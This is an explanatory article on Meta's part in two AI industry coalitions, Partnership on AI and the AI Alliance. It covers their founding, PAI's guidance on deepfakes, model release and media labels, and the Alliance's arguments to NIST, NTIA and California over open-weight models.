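# Meta in two AI industry coalitions: Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance

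## How Facebook and Meta came to co-found two AI coalitions

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, co-founded two AI coalitions. Facebook and four other technology companies announced Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit, in September 2016. PAI writes voluntary guidance on AI with academics and civil society groups. Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with 55 other organisations in December 2023. The Alliance promotes openly released AI and advocates for it with governments. Critics have called the coalitions lobbying vehicles for their corporate members. The evidence on that charge includes what the founders promised at each launch and whom Meta chose to represent it.

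### Facebook's research lab and the meanings of "open"

Facebook set up its AI research lab in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor, to direct it. LeCun was a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies most current AI. He later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The lab is known as FAIR, which first stood for Facebook AI Research and now stands for Fundamental AI Research. LeCun led it for five years, then spent seven as the company's chief AI scientist before leaving to start his own company (Fortune, 2025).

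Developers can release an AI model as closed, open-weight or open-source. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through a service, on the owner's terms, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. The developer may still withhold the training data and code, but cannot recall copies of the weights. "Open-source AI" is a stricter label, though people dispute exactly what it covers. It also requires the freedom to use and change the system, and enough information about how the developer built it to exercise that freedom. A model can therefore have open weights without being open source, and critics have faulted Meta's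 models for this.

### Partnership on AI, September 2016

PAI grew out of conversations among researchers at the five companies. They had been talking for about a year, and the idea of a joint nonprofit came up early in 2016, according to the trade publication eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, gave a similar account in a statement included in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI* (Hager, 2016), saying that "early discussions among colleagues" had turned into a long-term collaboration.

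Four weeks before the launch, John Markoff of the New York Times reported a more self-interested motive. *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which Stanford University reposted, described a worry in the industry that regulators would impose rules on AI, and a plan to respond by creating a "self-policing organization." The model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaign groups work together on free expression and privacy. Markoff's sources inside the project spoke anonymously, and he did not attribute the worry to any particular company, so the article is weak evidence about Facebook. Still, it links the project to the prospect of regulation before the group had a name.

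The companies announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society on 28 September 2016 at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division. The founders were Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, were the first co-chairs. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists the other leaders as LeCun for Facebook, Francesca Rossi for IBM, Ralf Herbrich for Amazon and Greg Corrado for Google. All six did or directed technical work on AI, and none came from a policy department.

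LeCun took Facebook's seat on the board and supplied the company's public statement, which Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*. "As researchers in industry," he wrote, "we take very seriously the trust people have in us", speaking for his profession as much as for his employer. Horvitz described a similar double role in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). Recalling how the founders drafted the group's principles, he said he had felt "extremely empowered to make decisions on behalf of the company", meaning Microsoft.

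The founders wanted the group to do research, recommend best practices and publish the results under an open licence. Its subjects would include fairness, transparency, privacy, reliability, and collaboration between people and AI systems. PAI later set out four goals: to share best practices, improve public understanding of AI, give researchers and affected groups a place to talk, and encourage socially useful applications. Each founding company would contribute money and research resources, though the companies did not disclose how much they had pledged. Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" organisation, Xconomy reported.

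The press release also included one sentence on government, which said that the partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies" (reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices*, 2016).

This was weaker than a ban because the founders stated only an intention and did not say how long it would last. The statement covered only the new organisation, so Facebook and the other four founders remained free to lobby on AI under their own names. eWeek reported that the group would stay out of lobbying "for the moment at least", a qualifier added by the reporter, not the founders. PAI later stated more firmly in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it "is not a lobbying organization", though it did intend to be "a resource to policymakers when relevant and possible", for example through research on best practices and on policies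 for AI. Such advice is not lobbying in the ordinary sense, but it can influence what officials later require.

At its launch PAI was still a club of companies. The founders had promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members, and they kept that promise on 27 January 2017, in a statement that survives in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). Apple, which had worked with the group since before the launch, joined as a founding member and sent Tom Gruber to the board. Six independent members joined at the same time:

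- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who later co-founded Anthropic
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute for International Economics

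That gave the board twelve members with equal votes, six corporate and six independent. Of the independent members' organisations, only OpenAI was building AI systems to rival the companies' own, and PAI counted it as a nonprofit partner at the time. Later in 2017, PAI announced 22 more member organisations. Eight were businesses, including Intel, Salesforce and Sony. The other fourteen included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often opposes large technology companies.

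LeCun stayed on the board until November 2018. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was a director of engineering who had built Facebook's applied machine learning team, so the seat moved from the research lab to the part of the company that put AI into products. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018) thanks LeCun for his service in the founding years.

### The AI Alliance, December 2023

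Seven years later, the founders of PAI no longer agreed on how to release AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT had been public for a year, and companies were competing to sell language models. Weiss (2023) explained in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* that OpenAI and Google kept their models closed, citing competition and safety. Companies with closed models argued that controlling access let them keep the models away from people who would misuse them. Supporters of openness answered that sharing speeds up innovation and stops any one company from getting dangerously far ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meta, IBM and Intel join alliance for open AI development*.

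IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on the open side of this dispute on 5 December 2023. The launch announcement of the AI Alliance lists 57 founding members and collaborators, counting IBM and Meta:

| Kind | Founding members and collaborators |
|---|---|
| Companies (25) | Aitomatic, AMD, Anyscale, Cerebras, Dell Technologies, Fenrir, FPT Software, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, LangChain, LlamaIndex, Meta, OpenTeams, Oracle, Quansight, Red Hat, Roadzen, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, ServiceNow, Silo AI, Sony Group, Stability AI, Together AI |
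| Universities (18) | Cornell, Dartmouth, EPFL, ETH Zurich, Hebrew University of Jerusalem, IIT Bombay, Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Imperial College London, Keio, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, New York University, Notre Dame, Rensselaer, Texas at Austin, Tokyo, TU Munich, UC Berkeley, Yale |
| Public bodies, research institutes and a hospital (8) | A*STAR (Singapore), CERN, Cleveland Clinic, ICTP, INSAIT, Mass Open Cloud Alliance, NASA, US National Science Foundation |
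| Nonprofits and foundations (6) | Fast.ai, Linux Foundation, MLCommons, NumFOCUS, Partnership on AI, Simons Foundation |

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were not on the Alliance's list of members. In July, those four had formed their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safety of the most capable models, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. Amazon and Apple did not join the Alliance either, so IBM and Meta were the only two of PAI's six corporate founders on the list. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research division, complained to Weiss that a very small number of institutions had dominated the past year's conversation about AI, but he did not name them when asked.

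The founders set six aims for the Alliance's projects:

1. Build benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools.
2. Advance open foundation models, meaning large models trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses.
3. Improve the software that AI chips need, so that developers have more hardware to choose from.
4. Support AI education and exploratory research around the world.
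5. Produce material to inform the public and policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation".
6. Start initiatives and hold events that encourage open development.

Most of these aims concern engineering and teaching. The fifth is different because "precision regulation" is a policy position. IBM had used the phrase for rules that target particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The founders included no counterpart to PAI's sentence about lobbying. Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president for AI research, was open about the ambition, telling Lazzaro (2023) in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* that the members could "drive the narrative in a way that makes sense to all of us". Two of the listed organisations, NASA and the National Science Foundation, were part of the US government.

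### What Meta had at stake

Meta had a greater stake in the word "open" than most other members. In July 2023 it had released Llama 2, a family of large language models whose weights outsiders could download if they accepted Meta's licence. Meta called the models open source. That summer, academic critics in a paper that Lazzaro quotes rejected the label as "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Others complained that the licence restricted what users could do, according to Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023).

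The Alliance had no definition of "open" when it started. Raghavan told Lazzaro that a working group would develop one, and that he expected it to recognise several levels of openness. Lazzaro concluded that Meta, having failed to meet the old ideals of open source, was setting out to change them. That reading fits Meta's interests, since a scale with several levels would have a place for Llama 2. But Raghavan, who proposed the scale, worked for IBM, and an honest scale would also have shown how far Llama 2 was from fully open.

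Meta also had a stake in the EU's AI Act. Negotiators in Brussels were due to hold final talks on it on 6 December, the day after the launch, and were stuck on how to regulate foundation models. A law that holds developers responsible for what others do with a model is hardest on a company that has released the weights, because it can no longer cut off a customer who misuses them. Meta therefore had good reason to want prominent universities and science agencies to join it in arguing for openness. However, the launch announcement does not mention the EU talks, and the dates alone cannot establish that IBM and Meta timed the launch around them.

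### From the research lab to global affairs

In 2016 the director of FAIR had spoken for Facebook. In the 2023 announcement, Nick Clegg spoke for Meta. Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was the company's president of global affairs and ran its dealings with governments. LeCun was still chief AI scientist and was publicly arguing for open AI, but the announcement includes no statement from him or anyone else at FAIR. His university, NYU, joined the AI Alliance.

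Clegg's statement was also more guarded than one might expect from the co-founder of an alliance for openness. He wrote that AI is better when people develop it openly, but that the Alliance would help its members make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". He similarly told Axios that Meta's priority was more open research collaboration, whether or not that led to more open models. His wording did not commit Meta to releasing any of its future models openly.

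Only Meta switched from a spokesman in the laboratory to one in the policy office. IBM put its chief executive in the announcement and sent two research executives to talk to reporters. The scientists of 2016 were also acting for their companies, as Horvitz's remark about deciding on Microsoft's behalf shows. The stated aims are therefore better evidence of how the coalitions differed than the spokesmen's job titles. PAI's founders disclaimed lobbying in their first press release, while the Alliance's founders made informing policymakers one of the coalition's six aims.

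The two coalitions overlapped from the start because PAI was a founding member of the Alliance. In the Alliance's announcement, PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, wrote about the importance of open science to "safe and responsible AI". She did not take sides against closed models, and could hardly have done so when Google and Microsoft were among PAI's founders. On launch day, the Alliance had neither a governing board nor its own safety rules. Axios reported that it relied on PAI's guidance for how to keep open models out of the wrong hands.

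## How Partnership on AI writes guidance, and what Meta did with it

PAI cannot make rules, so it changes what a company does only if the company takes its advice. Meta has had several chances to do so. Between 2019 and 2024, it ran a contest with PAI's oversight, cited PAI's recommendations when it released a large language model, and signed PAI's framework for AI-made media. It was also a partner while PAI wrote its advice on publishing model weights.

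### From steering committee to case study

To begin a document, PAI gathers some of its partners, which include companies, universities, charities and media organisations, into an expert group or a steering committee on the subject. Partnership on AI's *AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee* describes such a committee as "a formal body of PAI Partner organizations". Facebook co-chaired the first expert group on media with WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, and then joined the steering committee that grew out of it.

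PAI then consults more widely and writes a draft based on what it hears. Before publishing advice on risky research in 2021, it spent two years on workshops and small-group consultations, and looked at how biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers handle dangerous findings. The framework for AI-made media took four years and drew on more than 100 viewpoints, according to an interview in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* PAI sometimes asks the public as well. It announced that its 2023 guidance on foundation models was open for comment until 15 January 2024 and that it planned to publish a revised version that spring.

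Each organisation decides whether to adopt PAI's published guidance. PAI calls its foundation model guidance "a voluntary framework", and being a partner does not commit an organisation to any particular document. For example, PAI launched the media framework in February 2023, but Meta, one of PAI's founders, did not sign up until June. Only 18 organisations support that framework, while PAI has more than 150 partners.

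Supporters of the media framework do take on one duty. Partnership on AI's *Policy Recommendations from Five Case Studies Implementing PAI's Synthetic Media Framework* explains that each committed to publish a case study of how it applied the advice, and the group's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* reports that all 18 submitted one. But a case study is a company's own account of its conduct, based on an example that suits it, rather than an audit.

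### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

On 5 September 2019, Facebook, PAI, Microsoft and academics from eight universities announced a contest to build software that could detect deepfakes, with prizes totaling $1 million. Facebook's researchers used "deepfake" to mean a video in which a neural network has swapped one person's face for another's.

Facebook built the dataset, and Partnership on AI announced at the launch that its new steering committee would be "independently overseeing the Challenge", including its governance and the scoring of entrants. Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity* later described a more modest role, in which the committee guided governance and helped to shape the scoring, the leaderboard and the rules on access to the entrants' models. Facebook was one of the nine organisations on the committee, along with Amazon, Microsoft, the BBC and the New York Times,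 so the oversight of Facebook's contest was only partly independent.

Earlier deepfake datasets often used videos of people who had never agreed to have their faces altered. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook instead filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to it, in ordinary settings without professional lighting. The team used only 960 of them because it lacked time and computing power. Contestants trained their software on 119,154 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fakes.

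The entries were tested on two further sets of videos. Results on the first set, of 4,000 clips, appeared on a public leaderboard during the contest. Results on the second, a hidden set of 10,000, decided the winners. Facebook deliberately made the hidden set harder. Half of its clips came from the internet, and the other half showed actors the software had not been trained on, sometimes with a dog mask or flower crown added.

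Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. The best model on the public set scored 82.56%. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on that set. His model classified 65.18% of the hidden videos correctly, and no model reached 70%. Half of the hidden videos were fakes, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* blurred the two results by crediting the winners with the public-set figure. That figure may not measure accuracy, since Meta (2020) calls it "average precision" on its dataset page. The hidden-set score is a better guide to how the software would do on new videos, but even that score overstates how well it would work on a real platform. Dolhansky and colleagues noted that fewer than one in a million videos on such a platform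 may be deepfakes, so even a very accurate detector would flag more real videos than deepfakes.

In March 2020, Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* argued that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups needed better access to detection tools, but that forgers had to be kept away from those tools. One way to do both was to give trusted groups the code immediately and release it to everyone six to twelve months later, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) explains.

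Facebook promised to help the winners publish their code and to release the original footage. It did not share the detector it used on its own platform, which it had developed separately and kept secret so that forgers could not study it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*. PAI also worried about forgers, but Facebook's secrecy kept the detector from the journalists and fact-checkers PAI wanted to help. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, said the company would use the contest's findings to improve its private detector.

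### The publication norms and OPT-175B

Meta's clearest citation of PAI's advice came two years later, in May 2022, when FAIR researchers publishing as Meta AI released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. They built it to match GPT-3, an OpenAI model that outsiders could use only as a paid service. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that they were disclosing the training details, code and weights "following the recommendations for individual researchers" from PAI, along with guidance from the US standards agency NIST.

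Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) has advice for researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals. It asks researchers to report three things in every paper: what the work contributes and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. Reporting the computing power helps readers judge how easily a malicious group could copy the work. The paper also encourages researchers to discuss consequences with colleagues throughout a project.

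| Subject | What PAI recommended to researchers | What FAIR did with OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution and motivation | State how big the advance is and what it is for | Presented the model as a replica of GPT-3 that outsiders could study |
| Consequences | Discuss possible harms, at greater length for a bigger advance | Tested for toxic and biased output, and called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" |
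| Computing power | Report the amount | Reported 992 AI chips and an estimated 75 tons of carbon emissions |
| Training record and code | Nothing specific | Published the team's logbook and code |
| Access to the weights | Nothing specific | Published models of up to 66 billion parameters; gave researchers the largest on request |
| Licence | Nothing specific | Barred commercial use of the largest model |

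FAIR documented more than PAI had asked. The paper reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, a kind of problem developers usually leave out. The team also published unflattering results. OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, probably because its training data included a lot of unmoderated social media. The team knew how to reduce this but chose not to, because it wanted to replicate GPT-3.

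The discussion of consequences was thinner. The paper's main text deals with harmful output and hardly touches on deliberate misuse, such as mass-produced propaganda. For the wider risks, Zhang and colleagues mostly cite other people's work. PAI allowed that for small advances, and a copy of GPT-3 was a small advance in what AI could do. But the release made a much bigger difference to who could get hold of such a model, so it was poorly suited to PAI's rule of thumb, which tied the depth of discussion to a paper's technical contribution.

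FAIR's sentence also overstates PAI's role in the decision to share the weights. PAI had not asked researchers to do that. It mentioned staged release and limiting access to vetted people only as ways for a conference or journal to publish a risky paper safely. FAIR's terms for the largest model closely resemble limited access, but the researchers gave their own reasons for sharing it. They said that outsiders could not properly study a model without access to its weights, and that sharing one would spare others the carbon emissions of training another. Meta had released smaller language models before.

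PAI may well have influenced what FAIR wrote down, but there is little sign that it influenced whether FAIR released the model. The timeline in PAI's *Progress Through Partnership* lists the episode as Meta citing the norms and does not attribute the release to PAI.

### Labels for AI-made media

PAI's synthetic media framework is for those who build AI media tools, create with them or distribute the results. It covers consent, harmful uses and how to tell audiences that AI was involved. Meta builds such tools and also runs some of the largest platforms where people post what they make with them. Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023) reported that the two companies joined the framework together.

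Meta later announced it would label AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Nick Clegg said companies were settling on common technical signals through forums like PAI. Retail TouchPoints reported that the hidden watermarks and metadata in images from Meta's own tools were in line with PAI's best practices. This could mean that Meta followed PAI's advice or, equally, that PAI had written down what its member companies were already prepared to do.

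Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* summarises the case study that Meta had to provide as a supporter. In May 2024 Meta began to label posts "Made with AI". It then found that it was also labelling pictures with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had posted them. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover both content made by AI and content edited with AI tools. The new label is fairer to a photographer who has retouched a picture, but a viewer cannot tell from those two words alone how much of the picture is real.

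Complaints from users caused this change, as the title of the case study shows. PAI released the study on 19 November 2024 with four others and five recommendations. One recommendation was to define more clearly what counts as a "material" use of AI, which Meta had got wrong. So in this instance PAI learned from Meta's mistake after Meta had corrected it. Partnership on AI (2024) added a public record of the episode, from which other companies could learn too.

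The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, gave a harsher assessment in March 2026, when it ruled on a deepfake said to show the Israeli city of Haifa. The deepfake had drawn more than 700,000 views. The board overturned Meta's decision not to give it a "High Risk AI" label, according to Particle.news' *Oversight Board Overturns Meta Decision, Urges Dedicated AI Rules*. In a passage that TechYes quotes, the board found Meta's labelling "overly dependent on self-disclosure", meaning that it relied too much on posters to admit they had used AI. Unlike PAI, which had published a case study that Meta wrote itself, the board examined a case that Meta had handled badly and could reverse the result.

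### When to publish a model's weights

PAI's October 2023 guidance on foundation models applies more directly to Meta's business, because Meta published the weights of its Llama models. A developer selects its type of model and planned method of release, and gets recommendations for that combination. PAI's *Deployment Guidance* defines "open access" as a public release that includes at least the weights.

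Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) recommended releasing the most capable, or "frontier", models in stages and restricting access until the developer had demonstrated adequate safeguards. When the blogger Tim Boucher tried the combination of a frontier model and open access, he summed up the advice he got as "don't do that". But PAI did not object to open release in general. One of its later checklists, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), is specifically for open release of "advanced" models, the class below frontier.

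PAI took a similar position with the US government in April 2024. Partnership on AI's *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued that officials should impose special measures on open models only to address marginal risk, meaning the risk those models add to what already exists. This position suited Meta because it put the burden on regulators to show that open weights increased risk. It is also a reasonable principle for anyone who wants rules to be proportionate to the risk.

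Three months later PAI published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Partnership on AI, 2024). PAI acknowledged that the provider of a closed model may be able to respond faster to misuse than the provider of an open one. It also noted that "openly released" models usually come with licence restrictions, for example on the number of users or their location.

Meta belonged to PAI while PAI wrote both documents, but membership alone does not establish that Meta's staff shaped the advice. The advice also did not hinder Meta. Three months before the guidance came out, Meta had released Llama 2 on less restrictive terms than OPT-175B, which FAIR had limited to researchers. Whether PAI would have advised against such a release depends on whether the model counts as frontier, which the developer decides under PAI's system. Meta could keep publishing weights and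 stay within the guidance as long as it classified its models as below frontier.

### Tracking whether companies keep their commitments

In 2026 PAI compared the public disclosures of 13 developers with four practices that build on its 2023 guidance, such as sharing data on how people use a model and reporting serious incidents. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the study, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found moderate progress on incident reporting among the leading developers and limited progress among the rest. The public still does not know how common serious incidents and other harms are.

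The study also exposed a difficulty with open models. A company that has released a model's weights mostly cannot see what people do with it, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Guidance on reporting the effects of open models therefore faces "significant implementation challenges", according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The summary of results rates leaders and laggards as groups, so it does little to embarrass any particular company.

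In July 2026 PAI announced two larger projects. In the announcement, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field has plenty of principles but lacks proof (Partnership on AI, 2026). The first project, the Global AI Progress Hub, will be a public website where organisations record their actions, progress and outcomes. The second, an annual report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess whether those actions are having real results.

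Meta is still a partner, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*, so the projects could cover its promises on labelling and model release. The hub, which PAI plans to open to the public in spring 2027, has the same weakness as the case studies, because organisations contribute by invitation and describe their own actions. The planned annual report could be a tougher test because people from outside the partnership will help guide its methods, though PAI's partners are also helping to pay for the work.

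## What the AI Alliance argues and builds

PAI mostly advises the organisations that build and use AI, while much of the AI Alliance's advice is for governments. In 2024 the Alliance asked two US agencies and the state of California not to adopt rules that only the owner of a closed model could follow. In 2026 it took on the larger task of trying to train an advanced open model across several countries, with Yann LeCun as scientific advisor.

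### The comment to NIST

The Alliance made its fullest policy case in September 2024, in a nine-page comment on NIST AI 800-1. These draft guidelines from the US standards agency covered how to prevent the misuse of foundation models, for example to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The guidelines were voluntary, although the Alliance wrote of what they "mandate". Their wording still mattered because customers and lawmakers may come to treat official advice as the expected standard.

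The AI Alliance stated that the comment was "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization", so it is not evidence of Meta's position. The comment drew on members' work, citing PAI's July 2024 paper on open models and urging NIST to build on safety benchmarks from MLCommons, another founding member.

NIST had aimed its draft mainly at the company that first trains a model. The Alliance wanted NIST either to cover everyone who adapts, deploys or uses the model, or to ask less of the original developer. It argued that risk depends on how the model is used. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are the same technical task, but a mistake in the second could be far more serious. The developer cannot foresee every use, and the business that chooses a particular use is often better placed to check it.

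That makes sense for a bank that builds a product on someone else's model. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse, the subject of NIST's draft. A person who downloads a model to plan an attack is both its deployer and its user, and will not do a risk assessment. The developer may be the last responsible party to have had any control over the model.

The Alliance also objected that NIST had listed seven unsolved problems in managing misuse and then recommended practices that assumed they were solved. For instance, the Alliance said, NIST expected developers to measure threats but gave no guidance on how to define or rank them. The Alliance wanted NIST to call for research instead.

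NIST agreed that the methods were immature. The second draft of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes safeguards as often "brittle" and states that few techniques exist to test them under real-world conditions. But a lack of safety methods can also be a reason to delay a release. A company cannot tighten a model's safeguards after publishing its weights, so immature methods are a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones.

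### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Like PAI, the Alliance wanted officials to judge models by their marginal risk, or how much they add to existing dangers. Without that comparison, a model could look dangerous for providing information found in any chemistry textbook. The Alliance pointed out that the telecommunications agency NTIA, which, like NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department, had used the marginal-risk standard. It also quoted support from the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders mostly sell closed models, so advocates of openness are not alone in supporting the idea.

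The difficulty is choosing what to compare a new model with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 attacks of some kind succeed without AI, and that a new open model raises the figure to 12. The next developer takes 12 as the starting point, raises it to 14 and also reports a marginal risk of only two. After ten such releases, 30 attacks in 100 succeed, although each developer has added only two.

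NIST made this possible in its second draft by telling developers to count existing models among the tools an attacker already has. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, would show the accumulated risk. But it would also attribute the risk from the first nine models to the tenth developer, even though those models would remain available whatever the tenth decided. Marginal risk is therefore a fair test of a single release, but it doesn't work well for judging a policy that allows all of them because it leaves out the accumulated risk.

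Closed models further complicate the comparison because an attacker can use them only through their owners' filters and monitoring. An open model with the same abilities can therefore add risk.

### Duties that open weights cannot meet

The Alliance's last main complaint was that NIST expected developers to be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release, which they cannot do with copies on other people's machines. The Alliance saw this expectation as a defect in the guidelines, but the lack of control is equally an argument for caution about open weights. NIST warned in both drafts that once weights are widely available, the options for rolling back a model are "severely limited".

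The complaint also overlooked allowances that NIST had already made. The first draft of its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended monitoring "where possible" and suggested that developers of open models look for other ways to detect patterns of misuse. It advised developers who could no longer restrict access to plan how to apply lessons from incidents to later releases. Its more demanding advice for open developers was to publish weights only when they had adequately managed the risk of misuse.

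The Alliance proposed that, instead of controlling a model after release, developers test it for misuse, train it to behave safely and write guides for the businesses that adapt it. Developers would then collect reports of harmful output and pay people who find flaws, which NIST had already recommended. These steps are useful against carelessness, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken its safeguards. The Alliance conceded that developers "cannot control how others may choose to use or modify their work". Reports are also a poor substitute for monitoring, because an attacker has no reason to send one.

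The Alliance argued that openness improves safety because outsiders can find weaknesses that would stay hidden in a closed model. That is a real benefit, and FAIR had given a similar reason for sharing OPT-175B. But once someone finds a weakness, the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

### What NIST changed

NIST published its second draft in January 2025. It moved towards the Alliance on most points:

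| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | What the Alliance wanted | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Focused on the original developer | Cover everyone involved, or ask less of developers | Added advice for eight other groups, but kept the focus on developers |
| Immature methods | Listed the open problems, then recommended practices | Call for research first | Acknowledged that some goals may not yet be fully achievable |
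| Risk standard | Safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk" | Adopt marginal risk explicitly | Applied the guidelines to marginal risk |
| Theft of weights | Prevent it where secrecy is needed to manage risk | Make clear that this does not concern open models | Added "if necessary" to the heading |
| Misuse of open models | Consider other ways to monitor | Collect reports of harmful output | Added a feedback channel and work with the sites that host models |

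The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The changes are consistent with that account but do not prove that the Alliance caused them. More than 70 experts sent feedback, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also saw its own advice reflected in the new draft, and it too welcomed the draft's guidance for other groups in the supply chain.

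NIST also softened its advice on whether to release a model. In the first draft, it advised developers to go ahead only if they had adequately managed the risk, and otherwise to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. In the corresponding passage of the second draft, it mentioned modifying or delaying a release but not cancelling it. However, it added a suggestion that developers first offer a model through a service they control, to learn its effects before publishing the weights. The guidelines were still a draft in August 2025, according to an update to Werner's (2024) article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*.

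### NTIA and California's SB 1047

NTIA had already given the Alliance much of what it wanted. The agency had asked whether the government should restrict open weights, and the AI Alliance's *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* announced that the coalition had drafted a reply stressing what open models contribute to science and society. In July 2024 NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time", but should collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

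The AI Alliance called NTIA's report "forward-thinking" and listed six open models, including IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama, as examples of the value of openness. But NTIA's conclusion was provisional, and PAI found in 2026 that developers of open models struggle to collect the evidence it depends on.

In May 2024, the Alliance outright opposed SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to assess these models' risks and be able to shut them down. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, quotes the Alliance's warning that "technically infeasible requirements will chill innovation in the field of AI" in its case against the bill, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. A duty to shut down copies that others had downloaded would have been such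 a requirement.

Wiener had dealt with that problem by the time the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that he had promised to change the shutdown rule and clarify that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially retrained. A California Assembly committee analysis said the shutdown duty covered only models that developers "themselves control". Wiener confirmed the change in September, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). In late August, a coalition of opponents was still attacking the "kill switch" in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association.

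When the AI Alliance called for a veto, it wrote that its concerns from May "remain" but did not mention the amendments. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development and leave startups more dependent on closed systems. That argument did not depend on the shutdown duty, since the bill still required risk assessments for the largest open models. But the Alliance did not explain which of the remaining duties an open developer could not meet, so its case for a veto was weaker than its original objection. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

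Legislation was less prominent in the Alliance's news two years later. The five newest posts on its blog in early November 2026 were mainly about national control of AI and the Alliance's own projects. None of the headlines mentioned the EU's AI Act, US federal policy or SB 53, the narrower law on advanced AI that California passed in 2025.

### LeCun's case for open platforms

LeCun's argument for open AI is mainly about who holds power. At the United Nations in New York on 23 June 2026, he said that AI assistants will soon stand between people and nearly all the information they receive. If a few companies in the United States and China control those assistants, he argued, the result will be "very dangerous for cultural diversity, linguistic diversity", democracy and human rights (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*). Most countries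 cannot afford to build their own leading models, so LeCun concluded that they need a shared open platform to which they can all contribute.

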